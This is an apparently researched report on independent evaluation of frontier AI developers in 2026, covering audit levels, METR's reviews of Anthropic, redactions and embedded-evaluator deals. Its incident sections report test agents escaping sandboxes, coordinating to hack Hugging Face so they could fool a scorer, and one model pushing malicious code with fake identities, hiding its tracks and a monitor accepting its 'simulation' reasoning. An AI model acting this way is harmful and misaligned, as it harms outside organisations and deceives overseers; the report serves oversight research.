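At AAL-1, an auditor who tested the backdoored model might report that it refused every request for attack code. At AAL-2, the auditor could check how the company screens its training data and find the vendor that nobody had vetted. Audits at both levels rely on the company being basically honest. If the company had planted the backdoor itself and altered the records, only an AAL-4 audit would be designed to detect that.

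Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid. For example, an audit of a model's March version should lapse if the company retrains the model in April.

The scale is most useful for discouraging companies from presenting a quick test of one model as proof that the whole company is safe. It is less useful for comparing audits near the boundary between two levels, because "less reliance on the company" is a matter of degree. An audit can also reach one level on weapons risks and a lower one on security.

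### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, usually with access to non-public material. In four reviews from 2026, METR broadly agreed that the risk was low but often doubted that Anthropic had shown this.

In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, Anthropic assessed whether misaligned actions by the model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR received an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026).

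METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests, whose results might be unreliable if the model had recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It admitted that its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after a launch, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

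METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. It relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Reviewers could not have found that mistake by testing the model, which is a good argument for letting them see the underlying records.

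METR also pointed out that AI could substantially and dangerously speed up AI research well before automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The review shows that a company can be right about a risk without having good evidence. This matters because the company may use the same weak method to assess its next model, for which the answer could be different.

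Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer case about misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

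If a model is judged safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the case for safety weakens with each more capable release unless the other evidence improves. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but could not check whether Anthropic had described its tests and records accurately.

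METR had much more access for the fourth review. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement was important because the threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

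### When the evidence is redacted

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions from the autumn assessment, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's statement on the redactions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such important questions.

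The redactions are a bigger problem because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who trust METR to report what it saw may still wonder whether it drew the right conclusion. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the hidden material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers need that analysis to predict whether the acceleration will continue.

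Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, though it also suits the company. The conflict will arise in every assessment of this kind, because the best evidence about how AI speeds up research necessarily shows other developers how to do the same.

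Redactions can also make a company look safer than it is. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company has more reason to hide a weakness than a strength, so a redacted passage is not neutral evidence.

How much a review can show the public depends heavily on what the reviewer may say about the information left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In the autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. After the pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, so the public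 could not know whether the summary left out something important.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. The company could also show the withheld evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they agreed with the first. Outsiders would then not have to rely on a single organisation's reading of evidence they cannot see.

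## What happens when a test itself causes harm?

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had meant them to attack only simulated targets.

Hacking tests are riskier than most because the tester gives the model tools and tells it to break into something. Testers usually switch off the developer's filters against hacking, so the main protection for everyone else is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Sandboxes are rarely sealed completely, because many tasks require the model to install software or look things up. Testers may also run the same exercise thousands of times, which gives even rare behaviour many chances to appear.

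### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the first of these tests to become public. On 8 July it started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents.

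The isolation failed on both counts. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist later reconstructed what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

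According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also broke into one other outside service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

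OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Agents in training began leaving each other notes in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, so they shut it down, made some repairs and resumed testing two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

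The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their investigation did not cover the earlier warnings, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The public therefore still depends mostly on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

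### One testing company, four developers

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the break-in.

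Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. The first search missed some transcripts. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said it had since searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

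Other developers then reported similar accidents at Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents at outside testers, one at Irregular and one at the UK's AISI. Meta followed a day later, and Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the unintended internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. Google's case became public on 18 September. Some of the details below come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

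| Model tested at Irregular | Known harm | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine, changed its settings and viewed one person's data | Almost never considered that the target might be unrelated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued |
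| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually stopped |
| OpenAI model, not named | Broke into a real website and used its login details | Appears to have mistaken it for part of the simulation |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into a real website and altered its database | Not stated |
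| Google's Gemini, version not named | Entered protected systems at three companies | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Irregular and the developers have investigated the incidents or agreed to do so, and so has METR for Anthropic's four incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

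Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that disclosure had been unnecessary because Gemini had stopped and done no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws, as a company running a bug bounty does.

### The attack on a software project

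In AISI's own accident, by contrast, staff had deliberately connected the models to the internet. They expected the agents to download tools and to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and leaving accounts for later agents to use. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and put attack code on a server that anyone on the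 internet could reach, though the code did not work.

AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. General security monitoring caught the activity after three days, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI then scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October, and AISI planned a review by METR.

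### Bad isolation, bad instructions or bad behaviour?

Faulty isolation is the simplest explanation, and it fits the Irregular cases best. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. OpenAI's barrier had flaws nobody knew about, and at AISI there was no barrier to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. This is only partly true of OpenAI, whose monitoring had raised two alarms before the attack on Hugging Face. Poor isolation explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them.

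Badly specified tasks explain some of that. In Irregular's exercises, the instructions set no limits on where Claude could search, and several of the fictional targets shared a name with a real company or website. OpenAI had accidentally made the tasks impossible for many of its agents that first looked for ways to cheat. The early Opus 4.6 model broke its own target by mistake and tried eight times to end the exercise, but had no way to do so. In some runs, errors in AISI's instructions made it seem as if there was no legitimate solution.

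Clearer instructions would probably have helped in at least one case. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. But AISI saw agents overstep even in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside the task.

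The best evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from replays, in which researchers put different models in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed AISI's test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time, according to Kumari. The models faced the same isolation and instructions, so those are unlikely to fully explain the attack. In a separate hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

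In AISI's replays, researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When they asked the model whether attacking would be harmful, it often said yes but attacked anyway.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This evidence led it to withdraw that judgement in September, when it said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal.

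Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to describing such models as "going rogue", a phrase that can hide the human decisions that made the harm possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She is right about who is responsible, but that does not explain why some models attack far less often than others given the same task. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research notes that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent it, which suggests that it is hard to train out.

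Training may be part of the cause. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far. OpenAI's research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use an earlier message board, so it may have learned that such shortcuts work.

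The replays are also limited as evidence because they are simulations, so a model that says its target isn't real is correct. In Anthropic's replays of the malicious software case, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack in the original incident but continued in most replays, so Google's three good outcomes are only modest evidence that Gemini would reliably stop.

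The explanations are compatible. For Opus 4.7, bad instructions explain a good deal. For Mythos 5, it is hard to avoid concluding that the model itself behaved badly, and that better isolation would have kept the public safe without correcting the behaviour.

### New rules for dangerous tests

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. On 31 August it announced that they had resumed under new rules, which apply to every organisation that tests such models with weakened safeguards against hacking:

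- **No internet by default.** The sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and testers check this before every evaluation. Anthropic may allow exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.
- **An escape test first.** Under close supervision and with no internet access, testers ask the model to find a way out of the sandbox, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They also confirm that the task has a solution.
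- **An explicit scope.** The instructions list the permitted targets and actions. They must give orders ("do not access the internet") and not make claims ("you have no internet access"), because a false claim can lead a model to conclude that the real internet is a simulation.
- **Continuous monitoring.** An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

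Other organisations are making similar changes. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and its staff must now justify any internet access. Meta will require independent checks of isolation and will keep the names of real companies out of its scenarios. OpenAI promised to review its terms for outside testers, and Irregular is writing a guide to containment. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). A US senator, Blunt Rochester (2026), has written to Meta about its safeguards.

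Monitoring is probably the most valuable of these measures, since it can work even when the sandbox has an unknown flaw. Testers can switch off the filters that stop a model from hacking and still monitor which systems it attacks. But monitors can fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, while another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had argued that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that argument too.

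The rules also make tests less realistic. Without the internet, a model cannot fetch the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. Testing a model with a precise list of forbidden targets also shows little about how it behaves when a careless customer gives it no such list. AISI learned how Mythos 5 treats real people only because AISI's test was so permissive. Hobbhahn called that test reasonable practice, though he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

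### Can outside evaluators afford this?

Some of the requirements are easy to meet. Disconnecting the internet, writing a clear scope and checking that a task is solvable require little more than care, and these steps would probably have prevented the accidents at Irregular.

Escape tests and live monitoring take much more work. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. AISI's exercise had 122 runs, and watching that many runs of that length would take one person at least 1,220 hours, or about 30 working weeks. Evaluators therefore need automated monitors and staff who can respond at any hour.

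Outside testers also have to protect themselves from ordinary criminals. METR (2026) says that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR responded by spending more on security. It also did an initial search for evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests, and found none. A university group or small non-profit may not be able to afford even that search.

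Money alone doesn't guarantee safe testing either. The organisations whose tests went wrong included one of the richest AI developers, a specialist security company and a government institute.

Developers could lend evaluators a secure sandbox and a monitor, since they have to build both for themselves. This would spare a small group most of the cost, but the developer could then watch the test and perhaps stop it. A government institute could run a shared facility instead, although AISI would first have to show that its own new controls work. Without such help, small groups can still study public models with their safeguards on, which Anthropic's rules do not cover, but only a few large organisations would be able to test what an unreleased model can do without safeguards.

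## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they examine?

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who controls its access, and who controls what it publishes. A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or replace one whose last report was embarrassing. An evaluator that needs the company's money has a reason to avoid offending the company. A company that controls access can keep the evaluator away from its worst problems, and one that controls publication can suppress the findings.

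Anthropic and OpenAI announced several new arrangements with evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and the terms differ widely. Under the best terms, METR works at Anthropic with its own funding, wide access and the right to publish without approval. But in every case the company chose the evaluator and gave it access voluntarily.

### Why put evaluators inside the company?

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before an outsider sees it, for example by tampering with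 its successor. Testing the model alone would also not reveal risks from the company's procedures, such as monitors that miss some uses of a model or a poor response to an alarm.

The argument is convincing for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had weeks of warning signs that no outsider could see. But Apollo has a stake in it, because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research also acknowledged in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

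### Anthropic's pledge and its choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to an employee's.

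Later that month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI firm that the consulting company Accenture had bought earlier in the year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, according to AFP. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, under which they run a joint business group.

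On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what independence requires. The number of signatories later passed 200. They want embedded evaluators, at a minimum, to meet three conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
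- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

They also call for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business, because the joint group gives it a reason to want Claude to sell well. Direct payment doesn't break the letter's rule on money, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. But that rule is arguably too weak, since an evaluator paid the same fee whatever it finds can still lose the next contract over unfavorable findings.

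Anthropic's own requirements are stricter. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Faculty for its work. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

### The talks over editorial control

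Amodei's promise left open what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. To keep trade secrets from competitors, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

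Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

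Reuters saw contract wording that developers already use with some evaluators. It can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential in the ordinary sense, so unless the contract defines the term more narrowly, such a clause could let the company veto what the evaluator publishes.

METR's agreements show how much the terms can vary for the same evaluator:

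- **GPT-5.6 Sol, June.** METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish.
- **OpenAI's agent monitoring, July and August.** In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary with undisclosed redactions, according to Reuters. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.
- **Claude Opus 5.5, September.** Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

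### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

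The day before the announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is close to what METR had asked for, and also lets employees raise problems METR would not have thought to ask about.

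Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they are important enough. METR keeps the embedded team's work separate from the rest of its organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, which Reuters describes.

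| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic keeps new evaluators on tighter terms until they have shown they have the skills and can keep secrets.

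Limiting new evaluators' access is reasonable, because a careless newcomer could leak something valuable. Requiring approval of their whole report is harder to justify, because Anthropic could protect its secrets in tier 1 with the same narrow redactions it uses for METR. A tier 1 evaluator that wants promotion has to impress the company it is examining, which could make it reluctant to write a harsh first report.

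### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested its models before. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems and how to evaluate them, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
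| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

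Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from this one run. According to thezvi, which quotes all four sets of terms, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine its monitoring, but the two have not settled the scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their first assessment with another in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and have broader access.

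thezvi notes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its agreement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training transcripts, and can query intermediate versions of models.

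OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The same applies to redactions, though OpenAI may remove evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

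OpenAI's rules on staff interviews are much stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence, such as logs, showed the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its findings. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact. But an employee's account is most valuable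 when no record exists, which is also when Apollo depends most on OpenAI's confirmation.

### Does OpenAI offer "employee-like access"?

Critics argue that these terms fall far short of Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

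OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team in many cases, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The critics are right that the outside teams don't have employee-like access, since employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. But OpenAI still gives the four groups much that outside testers rarely had before, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

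A dispute over three fired employees makes the limits on staff contact look worse. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

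OpenAI rejected this account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety programme. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three employees shared. Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals may discourage others from talking to evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

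In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in writing that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said evaluators have access to transcripts, monitors and staff for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

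If Meinke's description is right, Apollo can't answer all four of its questions. Records from one stage of training may show what that stage rewarded, but not whether models tried to subvert control while employees were using them. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. How OpenAI responds when Apollo asks for the missing material is the more important test, and that was unresolved in early December. At least Apollo's agreement allows it to tell the public what it couldn't examine.

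### Doubts about METR

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement, where many people know each other. METR accepts free access to AI companies' models but says it takes no funding from the companies or their executives.

This reply deals with direct payment but not with friendships, shared beliefs or donors who also invest in AI companies. METR's published work is better evidence on those points. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports severely criticise the company's methods, which counts against the idea that METR protects it. But METR has usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, and a sceptic could say this is the conclusion Anthropic needs most.

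The need for future access may influence evaluators more than personal ties do. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

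METR and Redwood stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry was reasonable, but it means that OpenAI's power to refuse the next investigation affected what the public read about this one, even though OpenAI had not paid the investigators.

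Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, described the same pressure to Reuters. Evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", she said, even if nobody says so.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work on its premises to spot dangerous risk-taking early.

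The comparison with bank examiners fits METR's access well but not its power. A bank cannot refuse the examiners a regulator sends or replace them with a firm it prefers, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish and persuade, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, though doing so would probably damage its reputation. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish its conclusions, whereas US regulators generally keep their examination reports on individual banks confidential.

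The small size of evaluation teams is a further difficulty. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Six evaluators with the same access as employees also receive as many documents as employees do, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

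Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the break-ins during its hacking tests. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 600 years to read them all.

Embedded evaluators have to rely on samples and AI tools. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. An evaluator that used the developer's own models for this work would also be relying on the systems it was supposed to check.

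Krell's objection is decisive against any claim that six people have audited the whole company, but weaker against a small team that picks a few important questions and follows the evidence. Such a team can find serious problems, but it can't vouch for areas it did not examine. Its value depends heavily on choosing its own questions and hearing from employees who know where to look, so Anthropic's openness about staff contact may matter more than the number of evaluators. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, calling the METR arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for.

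### Who should pay?

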